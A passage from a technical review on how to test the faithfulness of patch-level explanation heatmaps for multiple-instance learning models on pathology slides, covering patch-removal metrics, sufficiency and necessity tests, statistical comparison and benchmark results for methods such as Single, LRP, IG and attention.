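$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\big[f(X) - f(X_i)\big]$$

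Here $X_i$ is the bag after $i$ removals, and the sum stops before the bag is empty. A large AOPC is good, but it also depends on the bag, because some predictions fall quickly whichever patches one removes. Early and colleagues therefore subtract the average AOPC of ten random orders and call the result AOPC-R. In the example, averaging over all 24 possible orders instead of ten random ones gives an AOPC-R of 2.03 for the contribution heatmap and −0.17 for the attention heatmap.

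The random orders require many forward passes and make the result vary from run to run. Testing one heatmap takes about 2,900 passes for a bag of 264 instances, the average for the colon images in Early and colleagues' study. They judged this infeasible for their comparison of many methods on repeatedly trained models. A slide with 10,000 patches would require about 110,000 passes, in which the model would process 550 million patches. SRG needs 200 passes and one million patches for the same slide, because it removes patches in groups and uses the reverse order instead of random ones.

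Both measures weight all parts of the ranking equally, although people looking at a heatmap mostly notice the highest-ranked patches. For one model trained on bags of handwritten digits, Early and colleagues scored the rankings against the true instance labels with a measure that emphasises the top places. MILLI scored 0.95 and LIME with random sampling scored 0.83, but their AOPC-R values were nearly identical, at 0.190 and 0.189. The researchers explain that MILLI ordered the most important digits better than LIME did, but the less important ones no differently.

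### Comparing methods across slides

A single slide gives little evidence about a method, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues computed the SRG of every method on every test slide. They included a heatmap of random scores as a seventh method. Because all methods are tested on the same slides, one can compare them slide by slide, which removes variation caused by some slides being easier than others.

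For each pair of methods, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference in SRG on each slide, drops any zeros, and ranks the remaining $n$ differences by size, ignoring the sign. $W^+$ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences. If neither method is better, $W^+$ should be close to $n(n+1)/4$. The test statistic $z$ and the effect size $r$ are

$$z = \frac{W^+ - n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}}, \qquad r = \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

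Seven methods make 21 pairs, and each pair was tested on the benchmark's 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and model, for a total of 1,260 tests. At a significance level of 0.05, about 63 would be significant even if no method differed from any other. The researchers corrected for this by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

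With hundreds of slides, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, so the effect size matters. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call an $r$ below 0.2 negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 weak to moderate, and above 0.5 strong. They took these thresholds from Cohen's $d$, which has no upper limit, but $r$ can't exceed about 0.87 on a large test set. They found the same pattern with a second effect size, the median difference divided by a robust measure of spread.

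The other summary is each method's mean rank across slides. On each slide, the method with the highest SRG gets rank 1 and the one with the lowest gets rank 7.

Mean rank and effect size can disagree because the mean rank ignores the size of the differences. Suppose method P beats method Q on seven slides, by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and loses on three slides by 2, 3 and 4. P has the better mean rank, 1.3 against 1.7. In the Wilcoxon test, the ranks of P's seven wins sum to 28 and those of Q's three wins sum to 27, so $r$ is only 0.02. But Q's average SRG is 0.62 higher. P suits someone who wants the better heatmap on most slides, and Q suits someone who wants to avoid bad failures.

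In one such case from the benchmark, an AttnMIL model that predicts HRD, Single had a mean rank of 1.5 and LRP 2.1, but the effect size between them was negligible. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call Single's advantage small but consistent, but a small advantage on every slide would give an $r$ close to its maximum, because the Wilcoxon test uses only the order of the differences. So either LRP beat Single on fewer slides but by larger margins, or other methods often ranked between the two when LRP did worse.

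Neither summary shows the size of a difference in the output's units. The median difference in SRG does, so it is worth reporting alongside them, at least for a single task. SRG values aren't comparable across tasks, since one may be in HRD points and another in units of risk.

### Keeping or removing only the top patches

Many users care about a small set of highlighted patches and not about the whole order. Two companion tests examine such a set. *Sufficiency* asks whether the prediction stays the same when the model sees only these patches, and *necessity* asks whether it changes when the model sees everything else. *GCE-MIL* defines them for a subset $S$ of the bag $X$ as

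$$\text{sufficient:}\;\; |f(X_S) - f(X)| \le \delta_s \qquad\qquad \text{necessary:}\;\; |f(X_{\neg S}) - f(X)| \ge \delta_n$$

where $X_{\neg S}$ is the bag without the subset, and the user chooses the thresholds $\delta_s$ and $\delta_n$. The idea comes from research on language models, where the ERASER benchmark of 2020 tested highlighted passages of text in the same two ways and called the second property comprehensiveness.

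Each test is one point on a patch-removal curve. Keeping only the top 5% of patches gives the point where 95% have been removed on the least-relevant-first curve, and removing only the top 5% gives the point where 5% have been removed on the most-relevant-first curve.

A subset can pass one test and fail the other. In the four-patch example, the full bag has a logit of 1.00, and the top two patches of each heatmap give these results:

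| Top two patches | Logit with only these | Logit without these |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: A and C | 3.75 | −0.83 |
| Attention: B and A | 0.88 | 1.50 |

The attention pair almost reproduces the original logit, because B offsets A much as it does in the full bag. The contribution pair raises the logit by 2.75, so it fails a strict test of sufficiency even though the prediction only becomes more positive. It does better on necessity, because removing it reverses the prediction. If the aim is to show evidence *for* a class, it makes more sense to count only a fall in the output as a failure of sufficiency.

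### What GCE-MIL found

*GCE-MIL* applied both tests to nine MIL models, including AttnMIL and TransMIL, on nine datasets with five-fold cross-validation. The subsets contained about 5% of the patches. The table shows the change in performance from the full bag, averaged over all models and datasets.

| Patches selected by | Only these kept | Only these removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
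| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradients | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.056 | −0.048 |
| Occlusion | −0.050 | −0.052 |
| GCE | +0.004 | −0.176 |

*GCE-MIL* describes the 0.078 for attention as a drop in macro-F1, the average over classes of a score that combines precision and recall, but only four of the nine datasets are classification tasks. The other five are survival tasks, scored by the C-index, which measures how well a model orders patients by risk. Keeping only the patches selected by attention lowered performance less than half as much as keeping only random patches, so attention carries some information about which patches the models' predictions depend on.

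The last row belongs to the paper's own method, which adds a selector to an existing MIL design and trains the two together. The selector gives each patch a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1. One part of the training loss penalises an average gate above 5%, and another ties the gates to eight written descriptions of tissue, such as "mitotic activity". If $c_{im}$ is how well patch $i$ matches description $m$, the selected patches cover that description to the degree

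$$v_m = 1 - \prod_i (1 - g_i\, c_{im})$$

If two fully selected patches each match a description by 0.5, its coverage is 0.75. A third such patch raises the coverage only to 0.875, so the formula favours patches that show something new. After training, the method keeps every patch with a gate above 0.5 and adds more until the coverage of each description reaches 0.95.

Removing patches causes a much larger drop with GCE partly because the model itself is different. GCE trains the model to rely on a small set of patches, so removing that set does more damage. Chraki and colleagues made a similar comparison on breast cancer slides and found that removing the patches with the highest attention hurt their CAR-MIL model more than AttnMIL. Such results can show that a new model is easier to explain, but they don't provide a better heatmap for an existing model. GCE's change to the model did not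 make prediction worse, as macro-F1 rose by 0.024 on average and the C-index by 0.014.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The paper also reports *complement degradation*, defined as the loss of performance after removing the selected patches. This appears to be the same quantity, but the averages differ, at 0.107 for attention and 0.277 for GCE. GCE is well ahead in both sets of figures.

Like One-Removed, the necessity test can miss patches that the model uses, because the slide may contain more of the same tissue. On BRACS, a breast dataset, *GCE-MIL* searched for separate sets of eight patches that each preserved an AttnMIL model's predicted class and lowered that class's probability by no more than 0.05. It found at least two such sets on 73% of the slides.

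Some methods first filter the slide down to a pool of candidate patches and then choose the final patches from that pool. One can compare the prediction from the final patches with that of the full bag or the pool. If the predicted probability is 0.90 for the full bag, 0.60 for the pool and 0.62 for the final patches, then the final patches reproduce the pool's prediction well but the full bag's badly.

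*CHARTER* (Jung, Choi et al., 2026) measured how much this matters by comparing two filters on 15 combinations of task and model. In four of the 15, the filter that did better against the full bag did worse against the pool. The ranking stayed the same in two and was too uncertain to call in nine. The paper recommends reporting agreement with the full-bag prediction as the main result whenever that is the prediction being explained.

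### Choices to fix before the test

The patch-removal test requires several choices, and someone who keeps changing them until a favourite method wins will learn nothing from the result. The table shows how these choices affect the SRG in the four-patch example.

| Version of the test | Contribution heatmap | Attention heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| As above: logit, one patch at a time | 3.22 | −0.88 |
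| Probability instead of logit | 0.48 | −0.14 |
| Two patches at a time | 2.29 | −0.31 |
| Tie between C and D broken in favour of D | 3.22 | −1.71 |
| Output for the negative class | 3.22 | +0.88 |
| Empty bag with a logit of 5 | 3.22 | −0.88 |

*Logit or probability.* Probabilities are easier to read than logits, but they hide changes in the logit on slides where the model is confident. When the logit falls from 10 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. With three or more classes, the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others.

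In the example, the SRG of the signed methods is the same whichever class is followed, but the SRG of attention changes sign because attention gives the same heatmap for both classes. A comparison can follow the predicted class on every slide or the positive class on every slide, but it should not mix the two.

*Group size.* On a slide with 10,000 patches, each of the 100 groups holds 100 patches. If a metastasis covers only 20 patches, the first step can remove them all, and the test cannot distinguish a heatmap that ranked them 1st to 20th from one that ranked them 81st to 100th. Smaller groups at the start would reveal the difference but would require more passes through the model.

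Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used all test slides, including those the model misclassified. This suits a test of faithfulness because a heatmap should also explain the model's mistakes, and developers looking for faults need those slides most. Using only correctly classified slides tests only how well heatmaps explain correct predictions. Two models may also be tested on different slides, since they may not classify the same ones correctly.

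Both curves include the full bag and the empty bag, so these two points cancel in the SRG. The value assigned to the empty bag therefore affects only the separate AUPC values. AOPC-R stops one patch earlier, so it doesn't require a value for the empty bag.

Exact ties are rare among attention weights but common in methods that give many patches a score of zero. Ties can be broken at random and the results averaged over several repetitions, so that the order in which patches are stored doesn't affect the result.

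Sufficiency and necessity tests also require fixing the number of patches and the reference prediction. On BRACS, letting GCE select 5% of the patches instead of 1% increased performance on the selected patches alone from 0.44 to 0.66, but going to 10% added almost nothing.

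## How patch-removal tests can mislead

A high SRG is good evidence for a heatmap only if the model makes sensible predictions for bags with missing patches. Even then, SRG measures only one property of the heatmap.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A MIL model can accept bags of any size without having learned to handle small ones. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues regard a bag with patches removed as a normal input because the model accepts it, but Luo and colleagues found that small bags can make a model much less accurate. They trained a TransMIL model on bags of 30 handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell sharply on bags of 12 or fewer, to 15% in the worst case. After training on bags of 1 to 30 digits, it stayed above 92% at every size. On CAMELYON16, Luo and colleagues compared training on 2,048 patches per slide with training on 500 to 5,000. The performance and explanations were similar, so they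 consider training on varied bag sizes unnecessary for real slides. However, 500 patches is still a large bag, so we can infer little from this comparison about bags of 100 patches or of one.

The benchmark's models were also trained on 2,048 patches per slide. A slide with 10,454 patches, the average in the 2024 study, falls below that number after 81 of the 100 removal steps, and the last non-empty bag has about 105 patches. Roughly the last fifth of each curve therefore comes from bags smaller than those used in training.

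The effect of shrinking the bag depends on the model. In AttnMIL with a linear head, the logit is still a weighted average of the patch outputs after every removal, so it stays within their range however small the bag gets. A nonlinear head's output is less constrained. If patches were independent and equally weighted, the average of 2,048 of them would have a standard deviation about 45 times smaller than that of a single patch. A tiny bag can therefore give the head a more extreme slide embedding than any in training.

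On the HPV slide, TransMIL gave every patch a score of at least 0.95 on its own but gave the whole slide a score close to 0. (Hense and colleagues call this error a false negative in one place and a false positive in another, but a score near 0 fits a false negative.) AttnMIL with a linear head could not produce this result, because an average of outputs that all favour HPV must also favour HPV. We can't tell from the Single scores whether the patches counted against HPV only in combination or whether TransMIL responds oddly to any bag of one patch.

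Another result from the same study suggests that moderately small bags do not by themselves distort predictions on this task. On correctly classified slides, removing patches in random order gave TransMIL an area under the curve of 1.00 (standard deviation 0.01), so the probability of the correct class barely changed until about 1% of the patches remained. If small bags do make this model's predictions unreliable, the effect probably starts below about 100 patches, although misclassified slides may behave differently.

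Removal causes a further problem in two designs because it also moves the remaining patches. The original TransMIL arranges patches in a square grid, so removing one shifts all those after it. If software fills a 100 × 100 grid row by row, patch 101 lies directly below patch 1. Removing patch 50 moves patch 101 to the end of the first row and puts patch 102 below patch 1. One could argue that the grid never matched the tissue, since software had already discarded the background and closed the gaps. The benchmark avoids the problem because, according to Luo and colleagues, who reused its models, its version of TransMIL has no positional module. The benchmark's results therefore don't show that removal is harmless in the original design.

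Removing a patch in MambaMIL changes the running summary. Suppose a layer halves the summary at each step and then adds the next patch's signal. Three patches with signals of 4, 0 and 0 give summaries of 4, 2 and 1. Without the middle patch, the summaries are 4 and 2, so the summary at the last patch doubles even though the removed patch had no signal. Real Mamba layers learn how much of the summary to keep, so the effect may be smaller or larger.

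Negative slides can reveal these faults. Under the classical rule, every subset of a negative slide is also negative, so one can run the model on random subsets of 2,000, 500, 100, 10 and 1 patches and count how many it classifies as positive. If the count jumps at some size, the removal curves should stop before they reach it. For mutations and survival, the subsets have no known labels, but a steady drift in the average prediction as bags shrink is still a warning. For models that use position or order, one can also run the full bag with its patches reordered. If that changes the output about as much as removing patches does, the removal curve partly measures the effect of position.

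### A possible advantage for Single

Patch-removal tests may favour Single because removal curves end with very small bags, much like the one-patch bags that Single uses. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental finding, and neither Hense and colleagues nor Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues discuss it.

When patches are removed one at a time in order of their Single scores, the last patch left has the highest score if the least relevant patches are removed first, and the lowest if the most relevant are removed first. No other heatmap can do better than Single at these two points, because a patch's Single score is the model's output for a bag containing only that patch.

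A bag of three patches shows how this can affect a comparison. An AttnMIL model with a linear head gives patch P an attention weight of 0.5 and an output of 2, patch Q a weight of 0.05 and an output of 4, and patch R a weight of 0.45 and an output of 0. P contributes 1.0 to the slide's logit of 1.2, and Q contributes the other 0.2. A contribution heatmap ranks P first, while Single ranks Q first.

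| Heatmap | Logit without its top patch | Logit of its top patch alone | SRG | SRG without the one-patch bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution: P, Q, R | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| Single: Q, P, R | 1.05 | 4.00 | 1.71 | 0.38 |

Single has a higher SRG than the contribution heatmap, but removing the patch Single ranks highest barely changes the prediction. Its lead comes entirely from bags with only one patch, and the contribution heatmap scores higher when those bags are excluded.

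On a real slide, the last group holds about 100 patches, so the curve includes no one-patch bags. Single may keep some of its advantage in AttnMIL, where the logit of any small bag is a weighted average of its patches' Single outputs. The advantage should be smaller in TransMIL, because 100 patches with high Single scores do not necessarily produce a high output together.

Small bags are a legitimate part of the test, since a heatmap that predicts the model's response to them reflects something true about the model. But most users want to know why the model made its prediction for the whole slide, and the early part of the curve is closer to that question. To check whether including small bags affects the result, one can compute the SRG twice, once from the full curves and once from only bags at least as large as the training bags. If Single leads only in the first version, its lead depends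 on the small bags.

### Patches that matter only together

Suppose a slide has one tumour patch, one lymphocyte patch and two normal patches. One model outputs 1 if the bag contains both tumour *and* lymphocytes, and 0 otherwise. A second model outputs 1 if the bag contains tumour *or* lymphocytes. For both models, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the tumour patch, 0.5 for the lymphocyte patch and 0 for the normal patches, so the heatmaps are identical. The removal test gives these results:

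| Model | AUPC, most relevant first | AUPC, least relevant first | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lymphocytes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Tumour or lymphocytes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Both heatmaps get the highest SRG possible for their model, yet one model requires both tissues and the other requires only one. Neither the heatmap nor the SRG can show this difference. The two separate areas do differ here, so reporting them alongside the SRG helps. On a real slide, though, many other factors also change these areas, so one could not infer the model's rule from them.

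Redundant patches can also make a good heatmap look bad, because they keep the most-relevant-first curve flat at the start. If half the patches on a slide are tumour and the model needs only one of them, the prediction won't change until half the slide has been removed, even with a perfect heatmap. If the tumour patches all give the same output, their order also has no effect on the curve, so the test can't show whether the brightest ones are the most relevant.

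Luo and colleagues address interactions by testing groups of patches instead of ranking single ones. Their method, Symb-xMIL, first assigns every patch to a tissue type. It then runs the model on every combination of types and compares the outputs with logical rules. The *alignment score* of a rule $q$ is a correlation:

$$r(q) = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\big(\lambda_q(S),\, f(X_S)\big)$$

Here $S$ is a combination of tissue types, $X_S$ is the bag with only those types, and $\lambda_q(S)$ is 1 if $S$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the normal patches, the example above has four combinations: neither tissue, tumour alone, lymphocytes alone, and both. The first model outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 for these. Its alignment is 1 with the rule "tumour and lymphocytes" and 0.33 with "tumour or lymphocytes", so the method distinguishes the two models.

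The researchers tested this on bags of digits whose labels followed a known rule. They grouped the digits into 4s, 7s and the rest, and scored 39 rules. When the correct rule was "4 and 7", meaning that a bag was positive if it contained both digits, it had an average alignment of 0.95, and the runner-up had 0.76. The correct rule also came first when it was "4 or 7" (0.99) and when it was "if there is a 4, there must be a 7" (0.97).

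Real slides are harder because someone has to supply the tissue types. For head and neck cancer, where no annotations existed, Luo and colleagues used software to classify the cells and estimate the tumour boundary, so errors in either step carry over to the rules. The number of combinations also doubles with each new type, from 8 for three types to 32 for five. Some combinations contain very few patches, so the model is again tested on unfamiliar inputs. The instability of these explanations led the researchers to discover the 15% accuracy on small bags.

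The best rule also depends on which candidate rules are included. When the researchers dropped all rules containing "not" from an analysis of CAMELYON16, the best rule changed for some slides, although 98.5% of the slides stayed in the same cluster. The best rule is safer to read as a description of the model's behaviour than as the rule the model computes.

### Scores with the right order and the wrong size

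Because the removal test ignores the size of the scores, it can't detect a heatmap that greatly exaggerates some patches. In the four-patch example, where all the signed methods have the same SRG, removing patches A and C together lowers the logit by 1.83. If we read each method's scores as amounts of logit and add those of A and C, the predicted drops are very different:

| Method | Combined score of A and C |
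|---|---|
| LRP | 1.50 |
| IG, zero baseline | 2.10 |
| G×I | 2.49 |
| SHAP | 3.20 |
| Single | 7.00 |

LRP and IG come closest here, but a single pair of patches is weak evidence, and none of these methods is guaranteed to predict the effect of removing two patches. Repeating the comparison over many random groups of patches would be a useful additional test. This test matters most when someone reads the scores as quantities, for example to say that one region added 5 points to a predicted HRD score. If the heatmap only has to show a pathologist where to look first, ranking the patches correctly may be enough.

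### A changed reference prediction

When researchers filter a slide down to a pool of patches and then choose the final patches from that pool, a comparison of filters can depend on whether the reference is the model's prediction for the full slide or for the pool. Jung and colleagues isolated this effect in *CHARTER* by keeping each trained model fixed and selecting pools of 1,024 patches with two filters. One filter took the patches whose internal representations had the largest norm, and the other chose at random. They then drew 32 patches at random from each pool. A draw counted as a success if the model's prediction from those 32 patches had the same class as the reference and a probability within 0.05 of it. The 15 comparisons covered nine models for lung cancer subtypes, three for TP53 mutations and three for microsatellite instability (a DNA repair defect) in colorectal cancer, each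 trained five times.

Four comparisons reversed when the reference changed. In these, the random filter was better at preserving the full-slide prediction, but the norm filter was better at preserving its own pool's prediction. For AttnMIL on TP53, the norm filter's success rate was 18.8 percentage points lower than the random filter's when measured against the full slide, and 19.4 points higher when measured against the pools.

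On the TP53 task, norm filtering shifted the average prediction by 0.16 to 0.23 before the final patches were drawn, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random filtering. The patches in a norm-filtered pool may also resemble each other, so 32 of them would easily reproduce the pool's prediction. That would explain the direction of the reversals, but the study did not test it.

Choosing the final patches at random is artificial, so the researchers repeated四 four lung subtype comparisons with a more realistic procedure that used the models' own scores to choose the 32 patches. None of the four was a reversal, although one had been with random choice. The reference still affected the size of the gap between the filters in three of the four.

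Measuring the shift caused by the filter is a simple safeguard. If $D$ is the distance between two predictions, $q_0$ the prediction for the full slide, $q_C$ the prediction for the pool and $p$ the prediction for the final patches, then

$$\big|D(p, q_C) - D(p, q_0)\big| \le D(q_0, q_C)$$

The choice of reference can therefore change the measured error by at most the amount that the filter shifted the prediction. If that shift is 0.01, the choice hardly matters for that slide unless the error is close to the threshold for success, but if it is 0.30, comparing with the pool could hide most of the error.

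### Disagreement among metrics

Research on other kinds of model suggests that small choices in a test can change its result. As Jung and colleagues note, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) showed that computing a metric differently can change both the measured faithfulness and the ranking of methods. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) studied how such metrics disagree and proposed testing the metrics themselves. A good metric's scores should barely change after a minor disturbance to the input or the model, but change clearly after a disruptive one.

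Removing patches from a bag avoids one source of disagreement between tests, the choice of what replaces removed pixels. Tests can still disagree because of other choices, including the size of the groups, the output to follow and the part of the curve to count. In the three-patch example above, dropping the smallest bags reversed the ranking of two heatmaps. A method that leads under several reasonable versions of the test is therefore a safer choice than one that leads by a wide margin under only one.

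*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. It covers methods such as IG and SHAP, whose scores are complete (they add up to the change from a baseline output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores). The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible classes of model, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for instance how its output responds to a small change in a feature.

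A patch's IG score doesn't determine whether the model's output will rise or fall when the patch's features change slightly. For example, suppose a bag has one patch with one feature $s$, and one model outputs $s$ while another outputs $3s - 2s^2$. Both output 0 at $s = 0$ and 1 at $s = 1$, so with a baseline of zero, completeness means IG gives the patch a score of 1 in both models at $s = 1$. But if $s$ rises slightly above 1, the first model's output rises and the second model's falls.

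The theorems show that completeness and linearity alone can't guarantee a correct answer to such questions, not that every IG or SHAP heatmap is useless. This applies to bags too, since patch embeddings are ordinary numerical inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A patch-removal test does this for one question, namely how the prediction changes when patches are removed in a given order. A good SRG would not justify a claim about what the model would predict if the same tissue contained more lymphocytes. Supporting that claim would require changing the tissue's features, or adding suitable patches, and running the model again.

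### Agreement with the model, not with the disease

A patch-removal test uses the model's own predictions as its standard, so even a perfect result can't show that the marked tissue is diseased. Jung and colleagues note that their own measure shows how well a prediction is preserved, not whether it is biologically or clinically valid.

Luo and colleagues used Symb-xMIL to examine how their TransMIL model, which had an average AUC of 0.995, behaved on the 160 CAMELYON16 slides with tumour. They sorted the patches into pure tumour, normal tissue, and a mix of the two. In the largest cluster, with 68 slides, the most common best rule was "mixed or tumour", as one would hope. But in a cluster of 25 slides it was "normal or mixed", so normal tissue could trigger a tumour prediction without any tumour.

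To check this, the researchers inserted normal patches from those 25 slides into matched slides from the negative class. The prediction changed to tumour in 21 of the 25 cases. For such a slide, a faithful heatmap should mark some of the normal tissue as evidence for tumour. Its high SRG would be justified, but it would direct a pathologist to normal tissue.

The researchers suspect that the model uses a shortcut in the normal tissue. The tissue may instead contain tumour that the annotators missed, because the CAMELYON16 annotations are incomplete. On a slide from a different cluster, two pieces of tissue looked alike and had similar LRP scores, but only one was annotated as tumour. Removing more patches can't distinguish a shortcut from a missed tumour, since the model would respond the same way to both. A pathologist would have to re-examine the patches that changed the predictions.

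## Which methods did best in patch-removal comparisons

In the four-patch example, Single, LRP, IG and G×I rank the patches in the same order, so a patch-removal test can't distinguish between them, but they differ on real slides. In the largest comparison so far, the 2026 benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, Single, LRP and IG did much better than attention, G×I and squared gradients.

### The 2026 benchmark

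The benchmark has ten datasets, each with one prediction task. Four are classification tasks: detecting metastases in CAMELYON16, distinguishing two lung cancer subtypes, predicting HPV infection in head and neck cancer, and predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer. Two are regression tasks in breast cancer: predicting the HRD score and predicting the activity of the AURKA gene. The other four involve predicting overall survival in breast, brain, kidney and colorectal cancer.

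The researchers trained AttnMIL, TransMIL and MambaMIL on each of 10 datasets, using embeddings from two encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, for a total of 60 settings. In each setting, they used five-fold cross-validation and computed the SRG of six explanation methods and a random heatmap on every test slide.

The models varied a lot in quality. The AUC was 0.97 to 1.00 for metastases but 0.62 to 0.71 for TP53, and the survival models had a C-index between 0.58 and 0.76, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This does not invalidate the comparison, because a heatmap can be faithful to a poor model. But we can learn little about the disease from a high SRG if the model is barely better than guessing.

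Averaged over all settings, Single had a mean rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and IG 2.8. G×I, attention and squared gradients had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. The ranks of these six methods and the random heatmap add up to 28 on each slide, so the random heatmap's mean rank must have been between about 5.1 and 6.6. The worst of the six methods was therefore at most 0.7 places better than random, and may have been worse than random.

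The effect sizes show the same two groups. Single, LRP and IG beat the other methods with strong effect sizes, and the differences among the three were weak to moderate. All differences between the groups were statistically significant in 58 of the 60 settings. The two exceptions were in metastasis detection, where IG did not differ significantly from attention or squared gradients.

The choice of encoder hardly affected the ranking, but the task and especially the architecture did:

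| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Classification (24) | Single and LRP about equal, IG clearly behind them, attention closer than in other tasks |
| Regression (12) | Single best, with moderate to strong effect sizes |
| Survival (24) | Single best, by a weak margin over LRP and a moderate one over IG |
| AttnMIL (20) | Single best in mean rank, with G×I closer to LRP than elsewhere |
| MambaMIL (20) | Single best, with moderate to strong effect sizes |
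| TransMIL (20) | LRP best, with moderate to strong effect sizes over Single and IG |

The rows overlap because each setting has one task type and one architecture. For someone with a TransMIL regression model, the second row favours Single and the last row favours LRP. The benchmark does not report averages for each combination of task and architecture, so this person would have to run the test on their own model.

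LRP's advantage on TransMIL makes sense because self-attention mixes information between patches, and Single ignores everything outside the patch it is scoring. AttnMIL mixes patches less, so Single misses less there. This doesn't explain why Single also does best on MambaMIL, which mixes patches too. Perhaps LRP is less accurate on MambaMIL because it has to treat several quantities in the Mamba layer as constants. Single may also benefit from the very small bags at the end of the removal curves, as the previous section explained, and the benchmark has no results without those bags.

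### Why attention scored so close to random

Attention heatmaps, the most common kind in the field, were much less faithful than Single, LRP and IG in almost all settings, and in several they did little better than the random heatmap. This does not mean that attention weights are unrelated to the prediction.

A heatmap gets a higher SRG when it gives high scores to patches that raise the output. Attention has no sign, so it can also give high scores to patches that lower the output. If an HRD model predicts a score far below 42 and attention is highest on the tissue responsible, removing that tissue first makes the output rise, and the heatmap gets a negative SRG. On a slide with a high predicted score, a heatmap that highlights the responsible tissue would get a positive SRG. When SRG is averaged over both kinds of slide, attention could look random even if it was always highest on the decisive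 tissue.

This would also help explain why attention was more competitive in classification. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities, but computing the SRG separately for slides with high and low predictions could easily do so. If attention does well on one group and badly on the other, it finds relevant tissue but can't show whether that tissue raises or lowers the prediction. A user who needs to know the direction still has to choose another method.

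### Two settings in detail

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe two of the 60 settings more closely. One is an AttnMIL model that uses the UNI2 encoder to predict HRD. Its predictions had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.63 with the measured scores. Single, LRP, IG and G×I had a much higher SRG than random on almost every slide, while attention and squared gradients often did not. Single and LRP beat all the other methods with moderate to strong effect sizes. Single had a better mean rank than LRP, but the effect size between them was negligible.

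In heatmaps for one slide, Single and LRP marked the same parts of the tumour as evidence for a high score. The model predicted a score 1.79 points above the cutoff of 42 for this slide, close to the true difference of 2.0. LRP also divided the rest of the slide into a small area of evidence against a high score and a large irrelevant area. Single did not distinguish these areas, probably because it ignores attention weights, so a patch with almost no influence on the slide's prediction can still look like evidence for a low score. Attention marked roughly the same structures as the other two methods but did not show which of them raised the score.

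The other setting is a TransMIL model that uses the Virchow2 encoder to predict survival in kidney cancer, with a C-index of 0.70. LRP had a mean rank of 1.4, and the next-best method had 2.3. LRP's advantage was weak to moderate over Single and moderate to strong over IG. All three beat the remaining methods with moderate to strong effect sizes.

The example slide had a risk score of −0.63, above the −0.94 that corresponds to an even chance of surviving each interval. Single and LRP marked similar areas as evidence of high risk, though with different colour strength. The attention heatmap marked considerably different structures.

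G×I was well above random on almost all slides in both settings, but it is among the weaker methods in the benchmark's averages. A simple method can therefore work reasonably well for individual models even when its average is weak.

### What the benchmark recommends

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues draw three recommendations from these results:

- For Transformer-based MIL models, LRP is generally the best choice.
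- For AttnMIL and MambaMIL, Single is likely to be the most faithful method, particularly in regression and survival tasks.
- IG is an alternative where Single and LRP would take too much effort to implement.

They regard these as a starting point and advise testing several methods for each application. They also give reasons besides SRG for choosing a method. LRP requires less computation than IG and separates positive from negative evidence, which Single often can't do. IG works on any differentiable model, and the free software library Captum already includes it.

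The concern about effort seems to apply mainly to LRP, since Single only requires running the model on one patch at a time. For most people, the practical choice is therefore between writing LRP rules for their architecture and using Single with IG.

### The earlier results from 2024

The same group had compared five of the six methods (all but squared gradients) in the 2024 study that introduced xMIL. Hense and colleagues tested them on the four classification tasks, using AttnMIL and TransMIL models with an older encoder, CTransPath. They removed the most relevant patches first and recorded the probability of the correct class, so a lower AUPC is better.

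| Model and task | Random | Attention | G×I | IG | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnMIL, metastasis | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| AttnMIL, lung subtypes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| AttnMIL, HPV | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| AttnMIL, TP53 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TransMIL, metastasis | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
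| TransMIL, lung subtypes | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| TransMIL, HPV | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TransMIL, TP53 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

LRP had the lowest AUPC in all eight rows, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant. The results varied widely from slide to slide, with standard deviations of up to 0.46.

The gap between Single and LRP varied with the architecture. Single's AUPC was on average 0.09 higher than LRP's on AttnMIL and 0.22 higher on TransMIL. Most of the TransMIL gap comes from TP53, where Single did worse than attention.

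Single overtook LRP in the overall ranking only in 2026. This is at least partly due to the added tasks, since Single did best in regression and survival, while in classification it only caught up with LRP. Single also did better on MambaMIL, the new architecture.

### The change in IG's standing

In 2024, IG was close to useless on TransMIL. Its AUPC was between 0.88 and 1.00, about the same as for random heatmaps, and for TP53 it was worse than random. In 2026, IG was in the leading group for TransMIL. Neither paper explains the change, and several things differed between the two studies:

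| | 2024 study | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CTransPath | UNI2 and Virchow2 |
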